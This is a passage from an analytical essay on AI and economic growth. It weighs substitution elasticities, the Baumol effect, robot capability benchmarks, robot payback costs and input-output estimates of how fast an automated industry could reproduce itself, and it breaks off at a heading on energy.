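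Cheap cognitive work would also make machines cheaper. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an essay by an engineer, argues that expensive equipment takes a great deal of skilled labour to make. An MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, largely because manufacturers make few of them and need specialised equipment to do so. The engineer got the cost breakdown from an AI model and does not trust its exact figures, so it is weak evidence for any particular number. But the principle is sound, and it makes the second row of the table too pessimistic over periods longer than a few years.

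Matthew Barnett made a similar calculation for Epoch AI in 2025. He had GPT-4o sort the job tasks in a US government database, and it classified 34% of them as remote work. He assumed that AI multiplies the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced workers take up in-person tasks. American GDP roughly doubles if σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, is 0.5. It grows more than tenfold if σ is 10, which he considers more likely. His production function has only the two kinds of work as inputs, so a shortage of machines cannot limit output.

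In practice, not all the workers would move, and certainly not all at once. Korinek and colleagues note that a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician or a nurse. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work switches between cognitive and noncognitive occupations. In their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, wages in noncognitive occupations are 34% higher than without AI, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is still unemployed. The second row of the table is therefore an upper limit in the short run.

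### When only a few tasks are left

Binder uses the same movement of workers to answer the sceptics. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow up to 20-fold without more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks can do the one that remains.

He is right about this even when σ is zero and no task can replace any other. With a higher σ there is more room. If people did every task to begin with, and machines then did 95% of them without limit, output would rise by a factor of

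20^(1/(1−σ)) = 20 × 20^(σ/(1−σ))

The factor of 20 comes from moving workers. The other factor comes from the earlier formula with *s* at 95%, which gives 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Multiplied together, they raise output 72-fold, or 400-fold at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use both expressions in their paper. They use the one with the smaller exponent to describe the gain from automating 95% of tasks, and the one with the larger exponent, 1/(1−σ), to work out how labour becomes more productive when it concentrates on fewer tasks. Their full growth model includes this effect, so the well-known 18% understates what their theory implies for an economy in which people can change jobs.

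But Binder's argument depends on how much work machines cannot do. If people must still do a third of today's work, moving workers to those tasks can only triple output before σ matters. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about four years, compared with eleven for a 20-fold increase. At Binder's pace of doubling every year, even the 20-fold increase would take little more than four years. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. That may well be true, but it fits poorly with his assumption elsewhere that nobody invents new technology.

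Jones and Tonetti show that if machines can never do the last 5% of tasks, output still rises a long way before growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. A permanent limit like this requires a strong assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) follows the economist Pascual Restrepo in defining a bottleneck as a task for which unlimited output requires either an unlimited amount of the task or an unlimited value for one extra unit of it. When σ is below 1, every task is a bottleneck. But if computing power grows without limit, people stay necessary only if at least one bottleneck takes an infinite amount of computing power to automate. If computing power is finite, a task that takes a large amount is enough to keep people necessary. Bottlenecks are therefore a much better reason to expect slow growth for a decade or two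 than to expect it forever.

### The Baumol effect

The same mechanism appears in prices, where economists call it the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Machines make some goods cheaper. If σ is below 1, people buy more of those goods but spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the sectors that improve slowly take a rising share of spending. Each sector adds its productivity growth times its spending share to overall growth, so overall growth slows towards the productivity growth rate of the slowest-improving sector.

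Suppose an economy initially spends half its income on a sector where productivity rises by 10% a year and half on one where it doesn't rise. If workers can move freely between the two, overall growth changes roughly as follows.

| σ | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 7.2% | 9.2% |

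Farming followed the pattern in the first two rows. It once made up most of the economy in many countries, but after enormous gains in productivity it now accounts for 1–2% of American GDP. Barnett cites British textiles during the Industrial Revolution as the opposite case. Powered looms made cloth far cheaper, and the industry's share of the economy grew.

The table leaves out new automation, which can keep the fast sector from shrinking by giving machines more to do. Jones and Tonetti find that new automation has been the main source of American productivity growth. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, when it was actually 42%. At least 87% of total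 factor productivity growth would not have occurred.

This history gives both sides some support. Improving machines that do a fixed set of tasks produces little growth, as the sceptics claim, but most growth has come from machines continually taking over new tasks. A technology that speeds up this automation should therefore raise growth.

The figures are shaky because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also lowered their estimate of the smallest gap across sectors from 5 points a year in their January draft to about 3 in the March draft.

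### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ for a world in which cognitive work is nearly free. Economists instead use estimates for other pairs of inputs, and the results depend heavily on which pair they choose.

| Inputs compared | Elasticity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour, mean from a survey of studies | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti |
| Capital and labour, two recent studies | 0.4–0.7 | Jones and Tonetti |
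| Three broad groups of occupations | 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues |
| Food and other goods | About 0.5 | Epoch AI |
| Skilled and unskilled workers | 1–3, perhaps 4 | Epoch AI |
| Remote and in-person work, US data since 2008 | 12.9 | Epoch AI |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 and argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour give an upper limit for it. When wages rise, firms use relatively less of the tasks that need people and hand some of those tasks to machines. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ covers only the first. The reasoning is good, but the limit could be 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which study supplies the estimate. It also applies to tasks in general, and cognitive and physical tasks may be easier or harder to substitute for each other.

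If σ is 0.5, their historical accounts imply that productivity from all sources other than better machines, including people's skill at their tasks, has fallen by at least 0.9% a year since 1950. That is hard to believe, which counts against a σ much above 0.3, but only if ChatGPT's automation rates are right.

They also cite the share of American business income that pays for computers and related equipment, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power multiplied. This fits a σ below 1 but is weak evidence of its size. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold over that time, a σ of 0.3 on a fixed set of tasks would have cut the share to below 0.2%. Either σ is higher or, more likely, firms kept finding new tasks for computers.

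The high estimates come from Barnett's analysis, which uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and in-person work. A survey of 682 estimates found that the skilled-unskilled elasticity mostly lies between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raises it to about 4. The match is loose, since surgeons and electricians are skilled workers who use their hands. Also, a firm that replaces a graduate with two school leavers has usually found other people to do the same task, rather than managed with less of it.

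Barnett's other evidence is the pandemic. Around a third of American workers shifted to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and mid-2020. Fitting a production function to such data gives an estimate of 12.9, which he advises readers not to trust. Only jobs that could be done remotely moved online, while builders and nurses kept working in person, and government spending supported incomes throughout. The pandemic showed that many office tasks can be done elsewhere, but it provides very little evidence about how an economy would manage with too few builders.

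Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which traces back to a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum, and they acknowledge that some estimates based on occupations are above 1. The available evidence makes a σ below 1 more likely than one above it for the first decade after AI automates cognitive work, but it can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. In the example with three equal shares, if workers move and machines keep pace, output is multiplied by 2.7 when σ is 0.3 and by 10 when it is 0.7.

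### Time and redesign

Substitution is harder at short notice. Enghin Atalay studied what American industries buy from one another and found elasticities of substitution close to zero. A carmaker that runs short of steel this month can't use extra glass instead, but given ten years it can redesign the car around aluminium.

Two models explain why the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is not fixed. *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019) derives it from how unevenly automation has spread among firms. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fixed cost of training or adapting an AI model for a task. Only firms that do the task often enough can recover that cost, so the elasticity depends on scale. If so, estimates from a period when few firms used AI may be unreliable for a period when most do.

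Firms can also change which tasks production requires. Online shops sell goods without sales assistants, though they need more drivers and warehouse staff. Binder points out that production requires dexterity today because people designed it around human hands, and a robot doesn't have to grip a tool that engineers can bolt to its arm. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new procedures for old tasks, like the tractor in their farming example, so they count a redesign as a rise in machine productivity and not as a change in σ. The two sides may therefore expect the same redesign but classify it differently. If so, arguing about σ achieves little, and they should argue about how fast redesign happens.

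Large changes can also lower the elasticity. A hospital can easily replace some appointments with video calls, but once it has moved every suitable appointment online, adding more remote doctors won't increase the number of operations it performs. Barnett applies an elasticity estimated from a modest shift in how people worked to a 1,000-fold increase in remote labour, though the easy replacements would run out long before then.

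### Coey's objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls Jones and Tonetti's historical work very reasonable but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect fast growth. Almost nothing in their model is specific to AI. Coey was responding to their January draft, in which faster automation raised output by only 4% by 2040.

His best objection is that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks in a fixed pattern, when in reality the scarcer a task becomes, the more money anyone can make by automating it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) provides some support with a model in which machines learn from data that firms generate by doing a task. As Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* explains, when tasks are hard to replace, the economy produces more data on the tasks that still need a lot of labour, which makes automating them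 more attractive. Although the Baumol effect is present throughout this model, automation outpaces it, and in the long run machines do everything, even with σ below 1.

The best answer to Coey's objection is that firms have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive work. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate this work first, so the historical pace of automation already includes the effect. Self-driving cars attracted enormous investment, yet Jones notes that they have taken more than 20 years since a famous robot race in 2005. The data model also gives no date for its long-run result. AI could still change the pace if one general system can learn thousands of tasks, because firms would no longer have to pay for a separate invention for each one. The strength of Coey's objection therefore depends on how general AI is.

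He also objects that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no "digital workers" that accumulate through their own investment. Both could bring cognitive automation forward by years, but they wouldn't raise the ceiling, because the formula already assumes infinite productivity in cognitive work. For example, if *s* is one third and σ is 0.3, a million more digital workers who can't lay pipes leave output at 1.19 times its old level. Faster AI progress can raise output past that limit only if it lets machines do physical tasks as well. AI may also, as he suggests, alter the parameters that describe how research produces ideas, but this wouldn't raise the limit either unless the ideas are about physical work.

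Coey's last point concerns work that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti let either a person or a machine do each task, so in their model a better computer never makes an electrician better at wiring. In practice, AI could make workers more productive, for example by diagnosing a fault and talking a novice through the repair. If AI made all physical workers 50% more productive, the ceiling in the example at σ = 0.5 would rise from 6 to 9. With the number of machines fixed, output would rise only from 2 to 2.25, because machines would then be the scarcer input. The omission matters, and AI guidance would also help displaced office workers learn physical jobs. But such help has limits, because people would still have to do the manual work, such as drilling holes.

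Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

### Weak links that are not people

Bayesian Investor accepts the idea of weak links but thinks σ "ceases to matter" once robots can do general physical work. The blogger expects this around 2030 and thinks the remaining weak links will then be things like energy. On this view, nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when such robots will arrive.

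This is half right. A shortage of electricity still holds back output when σ is below 1, and more so the lower σ is. But power stations, unlike electricians, are an input that can be accumulated. Scarce labour limits how high output can go, while scarce machines or energy limit only how fast it can grow, depending on how long it takes to make more of them. So σ still affects growth during the build-out, but it no longer determines where growth stops.

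The blogger also distinguishes between tasks that people value and tasks that growth depends on. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for several decades: calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and perhaps the deal help to make more machines. If robots could do the wiring, the other jobs would take a growing share of household spending, as Baumol's argument predicts, but factories could still multiply. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main support offered is AI's rapid gains on cognitive tests, which are weak evidence about its ability to do physical work such as wiring.

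## Whether AI would bring cheap and capable robots

Even very fast gains in office work fall short of explosive growth unless robots also take over physical work. How soon they could do so depends on when robots become capable of general physical work, how much each one costs to buy and run, and how fast factories can make them. Forecasters often merge these three quantities, but a perfect robot that cost $5 million would replace few labourers, and even a cheap one would barely affect world output if only 100,000 existed.

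### Binder's argument from remote work

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which together require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. An AI with those skills would need only motors and grippers to do physical work.

His evidence that the hardware is good enough comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and others have since built underwater structures and performed surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Robots may not need elaborate hands, since amputees farm and weld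 with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

Teleoperation is good evidence that existing machines can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they can do it at a competitive speed. Firms used it where a person could not go, so even slow and clumsy work was worth paying for. They may also have avoided using it elsewhere because a remote operator earns as much as one on site, so remote control saved no wages. That explanation favours Binder.

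An AI that could do every remote job could by definition steer robots, because steering a robot through a screen is a remote job. But AI might take over most office work years before it could do every remote job. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario describes such a period.

### Touch, training data and changing sites

The first argument for treating physical skill as a separate problem is about data. Forethought points out that office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Robot companies often pay people to teleoperate a robot through the same task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings.

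Robots have needed touch less than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, by training them on more demonstrations.

However, its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). The robot that used the key was about five times slower than a person. It also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

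Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be "transfer", the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A warehouse can do without it because the owner can design the building around the robots. A construction site changes every day, and robots there mostly handle single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Nobody had come close to building a robot that could assemble unfamiliar IKEA furniture. In the best attempt, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove in all the screws.

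Moving around is much easier for robots than handling things, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks at remote mines, so one part of the heavy industry an automated economy would need already runs with little human oversight.

Binder would reply to the transfer problem that an AGI learns new tasks on the job, as a new employee does. The dispute is partly testable, because if this is right, general AI models with little robot training should become good at controlling robots as they improve in other ways.

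### A model in which physical tasks stay costly

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* turns the sceptical view into a growth model. The paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, is that perception and movement feel effortless to people but take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics and logic take relatively little. In Restrepo's original model, computers can do any job given enough computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

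The extension splits work into cognitive and physical tasks, makes the physical ones much more expensive to compute, and allows some essential ones to be impossible to automate. If any are impossible, workers keep a fixed share of income, equal to physical work's share of costs, however much computing power grows. (This version sets σ at 1.)

In the numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year, and machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92 years. The 80-year gap comes from the assumption that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. The paper's figures are 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for language models and 10^15 to 10^18 for robot control, so the ratio could be anywhere from a hundred to ten million. With a ratio of a hundred, the gap would be 23 years. If computing power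 also doubled every year, the gap would be less than seven years.

The claim that some tasks are impossible to automate is harder to defend, because people do all of these tasks with a brain that, by one of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu used, makes about 10^15 calculations a second, and with a body that runs on 100 watts.

### Robots in late 2026

The best recent evidence for Binder is that general-purpose language models have started to outperform specialised robot software. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The test therefore measures some transfer to new places, though a simulation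 leaves out worn joints and slippery parts.

Progress on real robots has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models by having them control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

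Robot hardware can be cheap. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee giving GPT-6 Astra an inexpensive robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the model's painting was remarkably good.

Language models have also become better at controlling movement directly. Before GPT-6, researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but succeeded when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, got a different result with GPT-6 Astra and a two-armed robot. When the model worked out movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a harder test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it had to choose from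 preset movements, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on a simpler test.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into an index, in which language models now hold the top two places. The index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. It measures the odds that the best system beats an older robot model, so a ninefold rise could mean going from a 50% chance of winning to 90%. More concretely, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on five long-running benchmarks. If the recent pace holds, Playground expects the best system to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test on real robots by late 2027. The evidence for that forecast is weak because the recent pace covers only three months, which included two major model releases.

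Google DeepMind takes the other approach and trains a model specifically for robots. Its latest model, which Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), controlled a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The robot, an Apollo 2 made by Apptronik, sorted loose metal brackets into containers at plants in Hungary and Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, where it was 20–30% faster than its predecessor. The results in the table come from *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 智东西.

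| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

A 96% success rate is low for a factory. If it applies to each bracket and a car needs 20 of them, the robot would complete only 44% of the sets without an error, and at one bracket a minute somebody would have to step in every 25 minutes. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that machines unloading boxes in commercial warehouses exceed 99% reliability and may reach 99.9%, which would mean one failure every 17 hours at the same pace. But Apptronik's chief executive reported that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the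 Mercedes robot, so its success rate may rise quickly.

These tests leave out much of what an employer needs to know, including uptime, the share of working hours in which the robot is running. Google has not disclosed how long the Mercedes trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DYNA Robotics did publish results from a long run, but of a single task. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success and at about 60% of human speed. The earlier tests covered only ten or 16 tasks, a small sample of the hundreds that a builder or a maintenance worker does. The success rates also leave out the cost of each task.

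Overall, the evidence from 2026 supports Binder on the main question. Better general models have brought better physical control, and sooner than expected given the data problem. But the evidence doesn't yet show that robots are fast and reliable enough to replace most manual workers.

### What a robot costs and what it saves

Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock. At that rate it would work 8,760 hours a year, more than four full-time workers do.

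He bases his price on production at the scale of the car industry, since a humanoid contains much the same metal, motors, batteries and electronics as a car. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Rivière and Denain list a Figure humanoid at $130,000.

A more realistic sum needs more terms:

payback time = P / (H × (v × w − c) − M)

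*P* is the price, *H* the hours worked per year, *v* the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's, *w* the wage, *c* the hourly cost of supervision and *M* the yearly cost of maintenance. Each row of the table below keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The 20-hour day and the speed come from Rivière and Denain, and the speed is the top of their range of 3 to 10 times slower than a person. The supervision and maintenance costs are illustrative.

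| Change | Net saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None (Binder's case) | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| Works 20 hours a day | $219,000 | 7 weeks |
| Works at a third of human speed | $73,000 | 5 months |
| One $30-an-hour supervisor for every ten robots | $51,100 | 7 months |
| Yearly maintenance at 10% of the price | $48,100 | 7.5 months |
| Costs $150,000 | $36,100 | 4.2 years |

Companies would still rush to buy a slow robot for $30,000, because it would pay for itself in under eight months. If the slow robot cost $150,000, many would wait. The higher price alone would not deter them, because in Binder's original case it extends the payback period only to seven months.

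The robot's speed affects the payback time most. At a fifth of human speed, with all the other changes in place, payback takes 1.6 years at the lower price and 22 years at the higher one. At a tenth, the robot earns just enough to cover its supervisor's pay, so it isn't worth buying at any price. Forethought assumes that a robot works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker. It therefore values the robot's work at $240,000 a year, six times a manual labourer's pay, and a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. At the start of 2026, robots' measured speeds on most handling tasks were at most a third of the average worker's.

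Binder's calculation also leaves out the cost of computing. Toropov's experiment cost about $5 per episode, which would pay a $30-an-hour worker for ten minutes, and a person can select an object in seconds. In the table, a robot at a third of human speed earns $10 an hour and its supervisor costs $3, so computing would have to cost less than $7 an hour, which would pay for little more than one episode. Binder expects this cost to fall fast, as the price of any fixed level of AI ability has so far. Until it does, controlling the robot with a frontier language model can cost more than the robot. These models are also slow to respond, which *Robot-Use Agents* attributes to thinking time and internet delays. It describes both problems as probably solvable.

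Expensive robots already sell where they work well. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000–500,000 and appears to be faster than a person. If it worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, it would pay for itself in 1.4 to 2.3 years, not counting maintenance. A home doesn't have enough work to keep a robot busy. A household that pays $175 a week for cleaning would need about two years to recover the price of a $20,000 robot, even if the robot replaced the cleaner completely.

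If Binder's robot existed, its early price would depend little on its production cost. A firm willing to wait two years for its money back could pay over $500,000 for it. Manufacturers would make enormous profits while robots were scarce, and would have a strong incentive to build more factories.

### How many robots the world would need

Forethought reported in May 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Other kinds of robots are far more common. Amazon alone has deployed over a million in its warehouses, though most have limited autonomy. Most industrial robots still follow fixed scripts.

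The number of doublings needed is log₂(target / starting stock). The table uses round figures of 5 million industrial robots and a billion manual workers worldwide. If there are actually two billion manual workers, the first two rows each need one more doubling. The American target of 60 million comes from applying Korinek and colleagues' 38% share of noncognitive workers to a workforce of about 160 million. The table counts one robot as one worker, which is roughly right for a machine that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed. A robot that works without stopping at human speed would reduce the number of doublings needed by about two.

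| Starting stock and target | Doublings | Doubling every 6 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoids to 1 billion | 13.3 | 80 years | 27 years | 13 years |
| 5 million industrial robots to 1 billion | 7.6 | 46 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 humanoids to 60 million (United States) | 9.2 | 55 years | 18 years | 9 years |

The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Forethought cites a doubling time of two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars when demand for them was strong. That pace is optimistic for robots, because a welding arm bolted to a factory floor can't install a bathroom, whatever software it runs.

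The early doublings of robot production should be much easier than the late ones. Binder expects production to go from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Going from 100,000 to 30 million in four years would mean doubling about every six months. That is conceivable because investors would outbid other buyers for machine tools and construction workers, and car-part makers could switch to robot parts. But 30 million is only 3% of a billion, and by then robot-making would be a large industry that could no longer grow by taking over other industries' factories. Its growth would depend on how fast automated industry as a whole can expand.

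Delays in the three quantities add up. If capable robots arrived in 2030, took two years to become cheap and then doubled in number every year from 100,000, they would match the world's manual workforce in about 2045. Growth could accelerate well before that, because robots would do the most valuable jobs first. Still, expecting capable robots in 2030 doesn't require expecting explosive growth in the early 2030s.

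### AI that directs human workers

Physical output could rise before cheap and capable robots are available. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with a stage in which AI directs human manual workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, so that AI could watch them work and advise them. AI would also redesign processes across whole factories and coordinate large projects, adjusting plans as conditions changed. This stage requires AI to improve only at cognitive work.

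The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Running every firm as well as the top ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which the note rounds down to 10.

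Some of this is probably double counting, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average partly because they hire better workers. They may also own better machines, which other firms couldn't get from advice. The estimate also ignores the shortage of machines. If the whole tenfold gain acted like extra labour while the stock of machines stayed the same, output would rise fourfold in the textbook production function with α at 0.4, and only 2.2-fold at σ = 0.5. These figures are somewhat too low, because better-run firms also get more out of their machines.

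Over ten years, a tenfold rise would be growth of 26% a year, a fourfold rise 15% and a 2.2-fold rise 8%. Even 8% would exceed Moll and Imas's baseline, without any new robots. But the gain happens once, and it depends on people accepting constant monitoring and learning new jobs quickly. The camera recordings may prove just as valuable, since they would show how people do physical work, and robot developers are short of that data.

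## How fast an automated industry could build more of itself

Once robots can do manual work, growth depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Binder has calculated this industry by industry. His August article summarises a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The main calculation, in Part 1 (revised 9 May), assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that firms otherwise keep the production methods of 2017.

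### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every five years, and compiling the results takes so long that the latest detailed tables cover 2017. The entries are in dollars, but the roughly 400 industries are defined narrowly enough that dollar amounts track physical quantities, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, fairly closely.

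The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That suggests the tables work well over a few years of ordinary change. An automated economy would be a much harder test, because machinery's share of output would rise sixteenfold.

The tables show what an industry uses up each year but leave out the machines and buildings it owns. Binder adds these, and the rates at which they wear out, from government data on fixed assets. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. He also adds the roads, water systems and public power companies that private industry relies on, which brings total capital to about $34 trillion.

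If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, each industry's output has to supply the goods that other industries use up, replace worn-out capital, and add new capital.

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the goods used up, *D* the replacements needed and *B* the capital required. We set household consumption and exports to zero for now. The highest *g* that satisfies all the equations is called the von Neumann growth rate, and only one mix of industries achieves it.

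### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines. Each machine in the materials sector produces 4 tonnes of materials a year. Each machine in the machine-building sector uses 4 tonnes of materials a year to build one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each sector. The first 50 produce 200 tonnes, exactly enough for the other 50 to build 50 machines. Ten machines wear out, so the economy ends the year with 140, up 40%. The next year it puts 70 in each sector and grows by 40% again.

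Any other split gives slower growth. With 30 machines in materials and 70 in machine-building, the industry produces only 120 tonnes of materials, enough for 30 new machines, and growth is 20%. With 70 in materials and 30 in machine-building, growth is also 20%, and 160 tonnes go unused.

In equation form, building *m* machines a year takes *m* machines in each sector, so *m* = (*g* + 0.1) × 2*m*, which gives *g* = 0.4. Growth depends heavily on how many hours factories run. If the machines ran twice as many hours a year and wore out no faster, the same 100 would build 100 more, and growth would be 90%.

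### Results

Binder takes most of his data on factory hours from a government survey. The survey's "emergency" level means running day and night, as in a war, with realistic breaks for maintenance and cooling. He expects robot factories to do somewhat better. The table adds his constraints one at a time. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.85 means annual growth of 134%.

| Constraints included so far | Rate at today's hours | Rate at emergency hours | Annual growth, emergency hours | Doubling time, emergency hours | Rate with no downtime |
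|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months | 0.57 |

Consumption lowers the emergency rate by 0.27, slightly more than the other three constraints combined. With every constraint included, growth at today's hours is 26% a year, just short of explosive.

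These rates are much higher than the 28% a year that the AK model gives for an economy that reinvests everything and has capital worth three years of output. Binder's $34 trillion of capital is only about 1.7 times American GDP in 2017. With that ratio, the AK formula gives just over 50%, and concentrating on the industries needed for growth raises the rate further.

### Robot costs and consumption

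In the central case, a $30,000 robot replaces four full-time workers, and a server that costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre, replaces about 130. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, equivalent to growth of 58% a year, and output doubles in 1.5 years.

By Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in these costs would halve annual growth, although he wrote in August that it would not affect growth significantly. The tenfold case is not especially pessimistic, since a $150,000 robot that works at a third of human speed costs 15 times as much per unit of work as the robot in his central case. A rough calculation that adds the remaining constraints to the tenfold case gives growth of about 20% a year.

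Computing costs are even less certain, because the estimate he uses for the brain's computing power has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. In a forum reply under the name djbinder, he accepts that costs a thousand times as high could be "a strong drag" on growth, though he doesn't expect them to last long.

For consumption, he uses the Ramsey model, the standard economic theory of how much people save:

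growth = (λ − ρ) / η

*λ* is the von Neumann rate. *ρ* is how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption a year later, and *η* is how quickly they value extra consumption less as they get richer. His results fit a *ρ* of 10% a year and an *η* of 1.5. Published estimates of *η* range from about 1 to 2. At 1, growth would be 63% a year, and at 2 it would be 28%. Whether growth is explosive can therefore depend on how willing people are to save, even when robots do all the work.

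Binder argues that competition would push saving up. If two countries start at the same size with a von Neumann rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. The argument is plausible for military rivals but less convincing for households, which own much of a country's capital and may prefer to spend the returns.

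### Energy and oil

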